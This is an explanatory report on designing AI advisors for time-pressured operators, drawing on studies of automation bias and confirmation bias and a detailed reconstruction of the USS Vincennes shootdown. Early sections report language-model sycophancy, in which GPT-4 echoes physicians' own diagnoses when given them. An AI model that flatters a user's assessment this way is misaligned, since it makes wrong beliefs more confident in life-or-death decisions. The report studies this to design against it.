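# Designing AI advisors that counter rather than amplify operator expectations under time pressure

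## What does it mean for an AI advisor to counter an operator's expectations?

Decision-support software advises people who must act quickly on incomplete information, such as pilots, naval officers, ambulance crews and emergency doctors. The operator is the person who makes the decision and is responsible for it. The advisor is any software that informs, recommends or objects but leaves the decision to the operator. Operators usually form a working assessment within moments, before they have all the evidence. This assessment is a belief about what is happening and what will happen next, and most of the time it serves them well. But a wrong assessment can persist despite considerable contrary evidence, which is one disputed explanation of why the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. An advisor can make such an error easier or harder to correct, depending largely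 on how it presents the evidence.

Suppose a dispatcher sends a paramedic to a 58-year-old woman under the label "anxiety attack". Dispatch labels are often wrong. One of the 25 American ambulance clinicians interviewed for *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) had arrived at "abdominal pain" calls that were cardiac arrests. The woman is breathing fast, her fingers tingle, and her husband died last month. She is also sweating, feels sick, and her jaw aches. The paramedic decides it is a panic attack and asks an AI advisor whether that sounds right.

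The advisor could give two different replies based on the same six observations. It might say that fast breathing, tingling and a recent bereavement are typical of panic. This is true, but it would make the paramedic more confident that it is panic without teaching them anything new. Or it might say that sweating, nausea and jaw ache also fit a heart attack, that doctors have mistaken heart disease in women for anxiety, and that an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) would help to tell the two apart.

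From here on, an advisor amplifies when it raises the operator's confidence in the working assessment by more than the evidence warrants. It counters when it makes the operator more likely to correct a wrong working assessment, which is different from disagreeing by default. A challenge is a message or display that gives the operator a reason to doubt. If the woman really is having a panic attack, the reply about her heart was a false challenge, and the operator lost the time it takes to do an ECG.

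One paramedic told Hou and colleagues that an AI could go astray because "you ask the question a certain way", and a trial with 70 physicians supports this concern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave physicians written cases and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Some physicians consulted the model from the start. Others pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the model had not received them and 48% when it had. The sample is small and the researchers thought of this comparison only after reading the transcripts, but the gap is hard to attribute to chance. It looks like sycophancy, a language model's tendency to side with the user's view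 regardless of the evidence.

### Where the error starts

People distort evidence even without software. Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Anchoring is staying too close to an initial estimate. For example, a paramedic has anchored if they start out 90% sure that a patient is having a panic attack and drop only to 85% on hearing about jaw pain, when the evidence warrants something closer to even odds.

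An amplifying advisor feeds both habits, but it would also mislead an operator who had neither. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this for a user who updates beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The user has seen some evidence d₀, holds beliefs p(h | d₀) over the possible hypotheses h, picks one of them, h*, and tells a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and supply evidence from the way the world actually works, and with enough of it the user would converge on the truth, provided the truth was among the hypotheses. A sycophantic chatbot draws its evidence from p(d | h*), meaning whatever one would expect to see if the user were right. Averaged over many users, beliefs after one such piece of evidence d₁ equal beliefs before it:

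E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The users as a group have learned nothing, but each one mistakes the selected evidence for independent evidence and grows steadily more confident in whichever hypothesis they happened to pick. The reply about fast breathing and bereavement works this way.

Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. The error starts with the machine, whereas in amplification the operator is already wrong and the advisor makes them more confident. Without the advisor, an error caused by automation bias would disappear, but the operator would still hold an amplified error, though less firmly.

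*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) measured automation bias in this strict sense. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. The study counted only cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold and the second, after wrong advice, was on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite error from the same experiment, called false confirmation, in which experts were more inclined to go along with the AI's figure when it was close to their own mistaken estimate.

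Without a record of what an operator thought beforehand, it is hard to tell whether they deferred to an AI's error or would have made the same error on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, compared physicians who saw an AI's suggestions during a consultation with physicians for whom the software ran unseen in the background. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, 29 of 51 first diagnoses matched its error in the first group and 19 of 47 did in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent deference may be physicians and software independently making the same mistakes.

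Both effects can also appear in the same people. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 lay people to choose a diagnosis for a described patient, played them a spoken AI recommendation that agreed or disagreed, and let them choose again. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials after a contradiction and 1.2% after agreement, which deference alone could explain. Their confidence, on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.96 after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after contradiction, an asymmetry the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. The small fall is hard to interpret because it averages people who kept their answer and lost some confidence with people who switched and gained a little. The rise is easier to interpret. The researchers scripted the agreement in advance, regardless of which diagnosis was correct, so participants became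 more confident without gaining any information about the patient.

### The four cases

An operator can be right or wrong, and an AI advisor can agree or disagree. *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) uses these two distinctions to classify errors. *Reply to* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024), a response to an earlier article by Rosenbacke, covers the remaining outcomes with data from 109 physicians. The physicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first unaided and later with advice from an AI that explained its reasoning.

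| Operator | Advisor | What the physicians did, from Wies and colleagues | What a good advisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 853 cases: 795 kept the right answer, 58 dropped it | Confirms in a few words or stays silent, and claims no more certainty than it has |
| Right | Disagrees (false challenge) | 146 cases: 82 kept the right answer, 64 gave it up | Keeps such cases rare, and names its evidence so that the operator can reject the objection quickly |
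| Wrong | Agrees (false confirmation) | 150 cases: 131 stayed wrong, 19 switched | Forms its reading before receiving the operator's, and reports what fits badly even while agreeing |
| Wrong | Disagrees | 359 cases: 199 corrected the error, 160 did not | Points to the specific contrary evidence while there is still time to act on it |

Added up, the physicians were right 66% of the time alone and 73% with advice. The AI alone was right 80% of the time.

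When the operator has to decide, nobody knows which row applies. The operator sees only whether the advisor agrees. The advisor therefore needs to agree in a way that does little harm if both are wrong, and to object in a way that does little harm if the operator is right.

Agreement between advisor and operator gets less attention than disagreement, but it can also cause errors. In Rosenbacke's own experiment, in which 11 physicians made 330 diagnoses of recurrent ear infections, false confirmation, where the software agrees with a wrong diagnosis, accounted for more than two-thirds of all errors. In the skin data it accounts for just under a third of the errors that remained after advice. The share varies because it depends on how often person and software fail on the same case. Wies and colleagues treat the two as independent because the physicians first answered without advice. But the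 errors appear to be correlated, since both were wrong 150 times when chance would have predicted about 100, presumably because some lesions are hard for people and software alike. So even an advisor that has no access to the operator's view can amplify it, if the operator treats the advisor's agreement as a fully independent second opinion.

One proposal in medical ethics is that physicians use AI as a second opinion and look further only when it clearly disagrees. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, object that this rule misses every false confirmation, where the AI agrees with a physician who is wrong. They want physicians to decide before consulting the AI, and to be reminded that agreement can mislead. In the skin data, physician and AI were both wrong in 15% of the cases where they agreed.

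A different weakness of disagreement is that operators are not good at telling sound objections from unsound ones. The dermatology physicians gave way to the AI in 55% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 44% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026), 20 physicians predicted how lung-cancer patients would respond to treatment. The physicians adopted 74.5% of the AI's correct suggestions, while lung-cancer specialists followed 72.2% of the incorrect ones and non-specialists 63.6%. The AI explained its advice in both studies, so explanations alone evidently do not let people tell good objections from bad.

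### Why constant disagreement carries no information

An advisor's disagreement is informative to the extent that it occurs more often when the operator is wrong than when the operator is right. In the skin data, the AI disagreed with 71% of wrong diagnoses and 15% of right ones. Its disagreement therefore lowered the chance that the physician was right from 66% to 29%, and its agreement raised that chance to 85%. An advisor that always agrees or always disagrees would leave the chance at 66%, because its response depends only on the physician's answer, not the lesion.

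The advisor that always objects is the more harmful of the two. Over the same 1,508 diagnoses, it would have challenged 509 wrong diagnoses and 999 correct ones. If the physicians had given way at the observed rates, they would have corrected about 280 errors and changed about 440 right answers to wrong ones. More likely, they would have learned to ignore the advisor, even when it was right.

A constant objector might still help if its reasons brought in new evidence. However, evidence chosen to contradict a belief depends on that belief as much as evidence chosen to support it, and in an experiment by Batista and Griffiths it seems to have been a poor substitute for evidence that ignored the belief. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even, while a chatbot supplied more sequences that obeyed the rule. When the sequences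 came from a random list, regardless of the participant's current guess, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 14.1% when the chatbot picked sequences to break the guess, 8.4% when it picked sequences to fit the guess, and 5.9% with its default behaviour. The difference between 14.1% and 8.4% could be chance, and more people dropped out of the random condition, which may have inflated its success rate.

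### Three kinds of advisor

A recommending aid gives its own answer, usually before the operator has one. This can keep the operator from starting with a wrong answer, but it also risks automation bias, since the operator may anchor on the aid's answer.

A critiquing aid lets the operator judge the case first, then points out any errors it finds in their steps or answer. It is only as good as its ability to assess the case without being influenced by the operator's judgement.

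An evidence display shows the evidence for and against several interpretations without giving an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Confirmation bias*. They showed people a language model's arguments for both answers to a question before letting them talk with the model. This improved accuracy where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

### What time pressure takes away

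Time pressure here means that the operator has seconds or minutes to act, delay itself causes harm, and the action is irreversible. A paramedic who leaves a heart attack untreated cannot recover the lost minutes, and a naval officer cannot recall a missile that has hit. A doctor with a full waiting room is not under time pressure in this sense, because the doctor can usually call a patient back.

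The usual remedy for a hasty judgement is to think longer, and it works to some degree. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with 25 seconds to decide disagreed with an AI's wrong predictions more often than people with 10. In an emergency, however, the situation keeps changing while the operator thinks, so waiting has consequences too. The ambulance clinicians whom Hou and colleagues interviewed described tunnel vision on urgent calls and no time to argue. One said that when a partner suddenly changes course, you go along and "figure it out later". The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each case, so a design that worked for them may be useless in an ambulance.

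It is less clear whether time pressure also worsens the biases themselves. In the pathology experiment, half of the tissue images came with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues found automation bias in about 7% of estimates both with and without the countdown. The misled estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with only 19 such errors in each condition, this is at most weak evidence that time pressure makes the errors larger. The experts relied on the AI more under the countdown, but Rosbach and colleagues found less false confirmation, in that the AI's agreement with the experts' mistakes was more weakly linked to their acceptance of its advice. The countdown was also milder than the pressure of a real emergency, since no patient was waiting.

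Time pressure may change how biased operators are, but it more certainly leaves them less time to check. The advisor therefore has to compare the competing explanations before the operator asks, and present the result so that it can be read at a glance. For the paramedic, that might be a single line on a screen: "Jaw ache and sweating not explained by panic, ECG now."

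## Did expectation cause the USS Vincennes to shoot down an airliner?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's radar tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it.

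Expectation played a part, but probably not the one that made the case famous. The officers' testimony shows that they were expecting an attack and did not check what their colleagues told them. It is much less certain that anyone misread the airliner's rising altitude as falling.

Most of what follows comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led the inquiry. His team compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which recorded the radar measurements and many of the operators' button presses. Aegis did not record what people said to each other inside the ship, as Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, and this gap matters for almost everything in dispute.

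### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and military aircraft shared, while American and Iranian ships were fighting nearby. About a week before the shootdown, Iran had moved at least one F-14 there. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

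That morning, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers pursued them into Iranian waters and opened fire at 10:13. The Navy's historian, Cox (2018), confirms the crossing in *The Fog of War*. The airliner took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. Times in the table are Iranian local time, and miles are nautical.

| Time | The airliner, from the Aegis tapes | Aboard the Vincennes |
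|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | The crew label it "unknown assumed enemy", as orders require for any aircraft coming from Iran |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | An operator checks the airline timetable and finds no match. The track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military identification code, and the label becomes "F-14". One of the ship's two guns jams |
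| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. An officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | Reaches 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Towards the end of this minute, reports of descent begin |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key at 10:24:05. The missiles hit at 10:24:43, at 13,500 feet |

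The first serious error was attributing a military identification code to the airliner. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radar's query with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner answered in Mode III throughout, but the operator who identified aircraft saw a Mode II code, 1100, that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty traced this to how the operator's equipment worked. To query an aircraft, the operator placed a window over its position, but the window did not follow the aircraft as it moved. He had apparently left the window over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The weather was carrying signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked on the airfield there could have answered. The code appeared once, and Aegis never attached it to the airliner's track.

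Rogers never considered the aircraft without a label. Fogarty calculated that he had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Counting back from when the firing key was turned, that first report came at about 10:20, the same minute the label changed. General George Crist, who reviewed the report, wrote that the first thing Rogers learned was that an F-14 was approaching and not answering.

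The captain gave the radio silence a lot of weight. He should have given it little, because an airliner and an attacker would both have stayed silent. On the military distress frequency, the crew hailed an "Iranian F-14", which no airline pilot would have taken to mean his own plane. Ships arriving in the Gulf were briefed that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on that frequency. On the international distress frequency, the crew hailed an "unknown aircraft" and gave its course and speed, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to it during the busy climb.

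Still, the crew's expectation was not foolish. American ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before, and 125 of those aircraft were Iranian military, while two were airliners. These figures overstate the danger from any one aircraft leaving Iran, because crews challenge the aircraft they already suspect, but they reflect what a crew would have learned from experience.

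Rogers was also open to persuasion. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions he would expect from a fighter. But he was also fighting the gunboats, and had to turn the ship so hard to aim the working gun that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. When an officer stood up and said that this might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The officer had watched the altitude slowly rising, but according to the report he called out only his conclusion, and it had no effect. In this report's terms, he made a correct challenge about three minutes before the missiles were fired, but without the evidence that might have persuaded Rogers.

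### What Fogarty meant by scenario fulfillment

The second error was a report that the aircraft was descending. It came over an internal circuit from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the command team informed about tracks. His screen must have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty wrote that after the military code came up, the petty officer seemed to have distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". Fogarty called this scenario fulfillment and applied the term only to him, although he thought the operator who had reported the code was equally convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

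The evidence for the diagnosis is indirect. The petty officer was certain the aircraft was an F-14. By his own account, he used every break on the circuit to remind his superiors, in case the gunboats distracted them, and towards the end he was shouting. Fogarty could not reconcile the petty officer's reports with the tapes and asked the Navy's medical corps for help. It sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. So the diagnosis rests on an unexplained mismatch and a plausible account of the petty officer's state of mind. Fogarty wrote only that distortion "may have" played a major role.

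He also offered a more mundane explanation, which gets far less attention. The petty officer might have called out only the range, and listeners might have mistaken it for altitude. Or he might have mixed up the two figures on his screen.

The numbers fit this explanation rather well. The descent he reported was 1,000 feet per mile. Anyone who mistakes range in miles for altitude in thousands of feet will see exactly that rate in any approaching aircraft, because the range falls by one with each mile flown. He correctly remembered 11,000 feet at 15 miles. He remembered no change until 11 miles, when the range matched his last altitude in thousands of feet, and then remembered 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Expectation could still have played a part, since a man waiting for a dive has less reason to notice that he has the wrong figure. But if he did confuse the two, the original mistake was an ordinary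 slip, and expectation would explain only why nobody caught it.

The evidence on that last point is much better. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the altitude on a console directly in front of him but did not look at it. He told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". According to Crist, he also admitted that the holiday warning, the arrival of the F-14s and the surface fight had influenced his judgement. This is false confirmation between colleagues, because he already thought the aircraft was hostile and took two petty officers' agreement as a reason not to check.

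In October 1988, five psychologists testified to a panel of the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association. According to Roberts, they said that "predictable failings in human judgement under intense stress", compounded by complex technology, had clearly contributed to the shootdown. Roberts objects that they worked from the Fogarty report and the comments its reviewers attached to it. They contributed expertise but no new evidence, and in her view speculation had come to be treated as a finding by the time it reached Congress. The psychologists also asked for more research money, and Congress funded a Navy programme on tactical decisions under stress.

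Roberts cites an unpublished 1992 paper by Klein and Zsambok as an example of the resulting work. It used the Vincennes to raise the question of how stress affects decisions. Gary Klein is better known for the theory of recognition-primed decisions, in which experts choose an action by recognising a familiar type of situation. On that theory, Rogers's own reasoning may not have been distorted. An F-14 ignoring warnings and diving at a ship is a familiar type of situation with an obvious response, so the fault would be in the cues that reached him.

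### The aircraft that inherited the number

Rogers offered a rival explanation, which Dotterway (1992) set out in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis that Roberts supervised. In this account, the crew read a falling altitude correctly but took it from the wrong aircraft.

Ships in a group share their radar tracks over a data link, and each track carries a four-digit number. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had entered the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis automatically merged the two tracks under 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators.

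A few minutes later the old number, 4474, came back over the link from a British ship, HMS Manchester. It now identified an American A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending over the Gulf of Oman at about 459 knots. Around the 20-mile mark, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. Someone typed the number into a console instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and answered truthfully that 4474 was descending and moving fast.

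Cox presents this version as settled fact. Roberts and Dotterway (1995), in *The vincennes incident*, are more cautious and examine how much the swapped numbers could have contributed.

Parts of this account are well documented. According to Fogarty's timeline, the Manchester sent out track number 4474 at 10:21 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. During the next minute, an operator aboard the Vincennes called up that number for five seconds and got a reading of 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crewmen later remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 and 450 knots, though the airliner was flying at about 380. Fogarty denied that tracks had been confused over the link, but he was ruling out two aircraft holding one number at the same time, whereas Dotterway describes one number passing from one aircraft to another.

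That reading is hard to connect to the reports of descent. The petty officer who made most of them testified that he had noticed the number change to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles out. Anyone who typed 4474 would also have seen a range of 110 miles and a bearing well away from Bandar Abbas. Forty seconds after the five-second look, 4474 disappeared from the system. The aircraft had not yet come within 11 miles, the range at which the petty officer remembered starting to report that it was losing height.

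Dotterway plotted altitude against range for every reading of the suspect aircraft and found a correlation of −0.293. When she left out the single reading for 4474, the correlation became −0.997, almost a straight line. This shows that the 4474 reading belonged to a different aircraft, which was already clear from its position, but it doesn't show who acted on the reading. The story of the question and the typed answer came from Rogers, who had an obvious interest in it, though he called the track number only one piece of the puzzle.

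### Five witnesses and a second ship

The strongest argument against scenario fulfillment is the number of people who reported a descent. Rogers counted five, each at a different console. According to Roberts, Rogers quoted a Navy medical team that found it "highly implausible" for five or more people to share the same misperception. Roberts takes this to be the team that advised Fogarty, which would weaken Fogarty's case for scenario fulfillment. However, she dates the team's three-day stay with the crew to early August, and Fogarty signed his report on 28 July. The opinion Rogers quoted and the advice Fogarty relied on may therefore come from different visits or even different people.

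Agreement among five witnesses is strong evidence only if they saw the same thing independently. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted the petty officer and three others, and doubted that they had reached their conclusions separately. They shared a circuit on which one man was shouting that the aircraft was coming down. One of those who remembered a drop had only heard about it, because his console did not show altitude.

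Their memories also differ in ways that suggest several mistakes. One operator placed the start of the descent between 25 and 20 miles, about when the A-6 was in the system under the old number. The petty officer placed it inside 11 miles. Several others remembered altitudes of 7,000 or 7,800 feet. Fogarty's team matched one of these, 7,800 feet at six miles, to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile struck, so that man was remembering the falling wreck. Another remembered reading the military code on a display, but according to the tapes, the display's data never contained it.

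The five witnesses' testimony rules out the idea that everyone had the same illusion, which Fogarty never claimed, and only partly fits the track-number account. The most likely explanation is that several errors combined. A swapped figure led to the petty officer's reports, an earlier report perhaps came from looking at the wrong aircraft, and memories later converged on a single version.

USS Sides seems at first to offer a cleaner test. Its crew followed the same aircraft, heard the Vincennes call it an F-14, and saw it climbing. Two of them thought it was a regular Iranian passenger flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. People in the control room were yelling about a commercial aircraft. The captain, David Carlson, decided the aircraft was not a threat.

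Accounts differ on what Carlson thought the aircraft was. Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner and kept quiet because he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture. In Fogarty's report, Carlson gives other reasons: the aircraft would not pass close to his ship, F-14s were poor at attacking ships, and there were no radar emissions. He then turned his attention elsewhere. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* says he made sense of the evidence only after the airliner had come down. The last two accounts are consistent with each other, and in them Carlson dismissed the aircraft as a threat but did not necessarily recognise it as a passenger flight.

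Both explanations predict that the crew of the Sides would get the altitude right. They were not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for them, so they had less reason to expect an attack. They had also used the number 4131 from early on, so they had no old number to ask about. The comparison shows that the available data were good enough for a correct reading, but not why the Vincennes crew missed it.

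### What an advisor could have corrected

If the main fault was expectation, the remedy is to show decision-makers the altitude without their having to ask for it. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. Fogarty and Crowe both wanted this looked into, and Crowe suggested showing the word "ascending" or "descending" beside each aircraft. The direction matters more than the figure. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) explain that crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 as suspicious, but find altitudes in between hard to interpret. Flight 655 spent about its last two minutes in that middle band or just below it. Such a display might not have changed the petty officer's mind, but it would have given Rogers and his air-threat adviser a source that did not depend on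 him.

If the fault was the track number, a better display of 4474 would not have helped and could have done harm. An advisor that took Rogers's question literally would have told him, correctly, that 4474 was descending at high speed, making him surer that he faced an attack. The advisor would have needed to work out which aircraft he meant and tell him that it was now tracked as 4131 and was climbing, while 4474 was a friendly aircraft 110 miles away.

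The false identification code left more time for correction than the reports of descent did. Those reports began 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. By the petty officer's recollection, they began even later, because the tapes put the aircraft between 11 and 12 miles away when Rogers turned the key. The false code came up nearly four minutes earlier. Software that compared positions could have flagged at once that the military reply came from about 47 miles away, while the aircraft was 34 miles away. Fogarty recommended a simpler fix, a window that follows the aircraft.

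The reviewers disagreed about whether any of this would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought that without the military code the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would probably have treated it the same way. He also argued that the airliner's true altitude, 13,000 feet, was still low enough to attack from. Crist thought the last report of descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

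Crowe is right that correcting two errors would not have proved the aircraft harmless. But he treats the remaining signs as evidence of an attack, when most of them fitted an airliner equally well. The aircraft did not answer, it gave off no radar signals that the ship could detect, and it flew towards a ship that had moved to within a mile of the airway's centre line. An advisor could have marked these signs as uninformative and presented the steady climb and the civil code as evidence against an attack. An advisor that started from the crew's identification of an F-14 would have found all these signs consistent with it and amplified the error.

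### When the mistake ran the other way

Fourteen months earlier, the crew of the frigate USS Stark faced a similar choice in the same waters and made the opposite mistake. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet approached the ship. The captain did not think it was a threat and did not fire. The jet's missiles killed 37 sailors (Hutchins and colleagues misprint the figure as 27). Afterwards American commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for the first shot, and Fogarty listed the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision. An advisor built only to prevent another Vincennes, by reminding the captain that the contact might be harmless, would have reinforced the mistake aboard the Stark.

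In other shootdowns, the error came from the automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and the crews had very little time to question it. This is closer to automation bias. Aboard the Vincennes, the ship's system had the correct altitude and civil code, but the crew relied on what they told each other, so more automation would have helped.

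The problem outlasted the displays of the 1980s. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived, and the Navy opened an investigation.

### What one case cannot settle

Readers of the Vincennes timeline today know that the aircraft was an airliner, so they know which entries to look at. Rogers gave the investigators sixteen reasons for thinking it was hostile. With hindsight, the altitude stands out from the other fifteen, but in the control room it was one spoken report among many during a gunfight. The witnesses also had hindsight, because they knew what they had hit by the time they testified, and some of what they remembered had happened after the missiles.

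The record has gaps where evidence matters most. The tapes did not preserve what Rogers and his two senior officers called up on their own displays, or what anyone said on the circuit that carried the reports of descent. So nobody can confirm that Rogers asked about 4474, or hear whether the petty officer said "ten thousand feet" or just "ten". It is also impossible to rerun the morning with the altitude on the large screen to find out whether Crowe or Crist was right.

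The evidence is also limited by which cases get investigated. In the month before the shootdown, American crews in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft without shooting one down. They presumably trusted their colleagues' reports and acted on early labels then too, but nobody reviewed the tapes to find out how often those reports and labels were right.

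## How do experienced operators decide in seconds, and why do they sometimes hold on to a wrong assessment?

Experienced operators recognise a situation as a familiar type, and a typical action comes to mind with it, so they rarely choose between options. This is fast enough for responding to a fire or an approaching aircraft, and it usually works. But recognition also shapes where operators look and what they expect to see. Those who misidentify the situation tend to miss evidence against their assessment or find a reason to discount it.

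### Recognition before choice

Gary Klein based his theory of recognition-primed decisions on interviews with American fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. In *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (1997), he recalls that his group went through more than 30 difficult incidents and expected to find that commanders compared a few options. The commanders said they had not compared any. They made more than 80% of their decisions in less than a minute, and the situation changed an average of five times per incident.

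In Klein's model, the operator first matches the situation to a familiar type. The match supplies the cues that matter, an expectation of what will happen next, goals that make sense, and a typical action. A paramedic who recognises a panic attack attends to the fast breathing and tingling, expects both to ease, aims to calm the patient, and starts coaching her to breathe slowly.

If the operator has any doubt about the action, they imagine carrying it out, which Klein calls mental simulation. If the action works in the simulation, they take it. If it has a flaw, they try to fix it, and if they can't, they consider the next most typical action. They are looking for the first action that will work, which need not be the best one.

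Klein distinguishes three levels of complexity. In the simplest and probably most common case, the operator recognises the situation and acts at once. If the situation is unclear or something unexpected happens, the operator has to work out what is going on before acting. If the situation is clear but the usual response might not work, the operator tests that response by mental simulation.

Operators often spend more effort working out what is happening than deciding what to do. Hutchins and colleagues, whose Navy programme built displays on this model, point out that earlier decision aids mostly generated and compared options, the task experienced officers needed least help with.

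Klein's group tested whether the first option that comes to mind is usually a good one. Sixteen chess players, some mediocre and some very strong, thought aloud about four positions from games that grandmasters had analysed. The grandmasters had awarded points to 41 of the 64 first moves the players mentioned, but to only about one in six of all legal moves. In an earlier experiment, the researchers compared games played at about 2.6 minutes per move with games played at about 6 seconds per move. The blunder rate rose from 11% to 25% among class B players, who rank one class below the very strong players in the think-aloud study, but stayed at 7 or 8% among experts. Experience therefore protects against time pressure, at least in a game where players can see the whole board and soon find out which moves were mistakes.

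### Stories for what does not fit

When no familiar type fits, operators build a story, a sequence of causes and intentions that would explain what they have observed. In Klein's example, an unidentified aircraft was flying an erratic course, which made sense if it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier.

The idea of story generation owes much to Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who found that jurors arrange the evidence from a trial into a narrative and that the narrative determines their verdict. Hutchins and colleagues summarise the theory as saying that whether people accept a story, and how sure they feel of it, depends on how much of the evidence it covers, how coherent it is, whether it is the only plausible story, and how well it fits one of the available decisions. To check whether a story is the only plausible one, people have to try to think of another, and this is presumably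 the first step they skip when they are in a hurry.

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, examined how often naval officers rely on stories. They interviewed 31 experienced members of Aegis crews, reconstructed 14 real incidents, and identified 183 decisions in them. Of these, 103 were assessments of the situation, which the officers always reached either by matching features to a known type or by building a story. Later papers attribute 87% of the assessments to feature matching and either 12% (Klein) or 13% (Hutchins and colleagues) to stories. Klein adds that the story was nonetheless the key part of the decision in several incidents.

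The other 80 decisions were about what to do. Kaempf and colleagues found that officers compared several options in only 5% of them. In a later count that Klein cites, officers compared options in 4% of 78 such decisions, used mental simulation in 18%, and made no deliberate evaluation in the rest. According to Hutchins and colleagues, only 20 of the 80 actions were meant to be final. Officers took 24 to improve their tactical position, 22 to manage resources, and 14 to get more information. An advisor therefore has many chances to help before anyone decides whether to fire.

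These figures are based on how officers remembered deciding, and someone who briefly weighed two options might have forgotten doing so by the time of the interview. The figures also don't measure how often officers matched a situation to the right type, which matters more for an advisor than how often they used matching.

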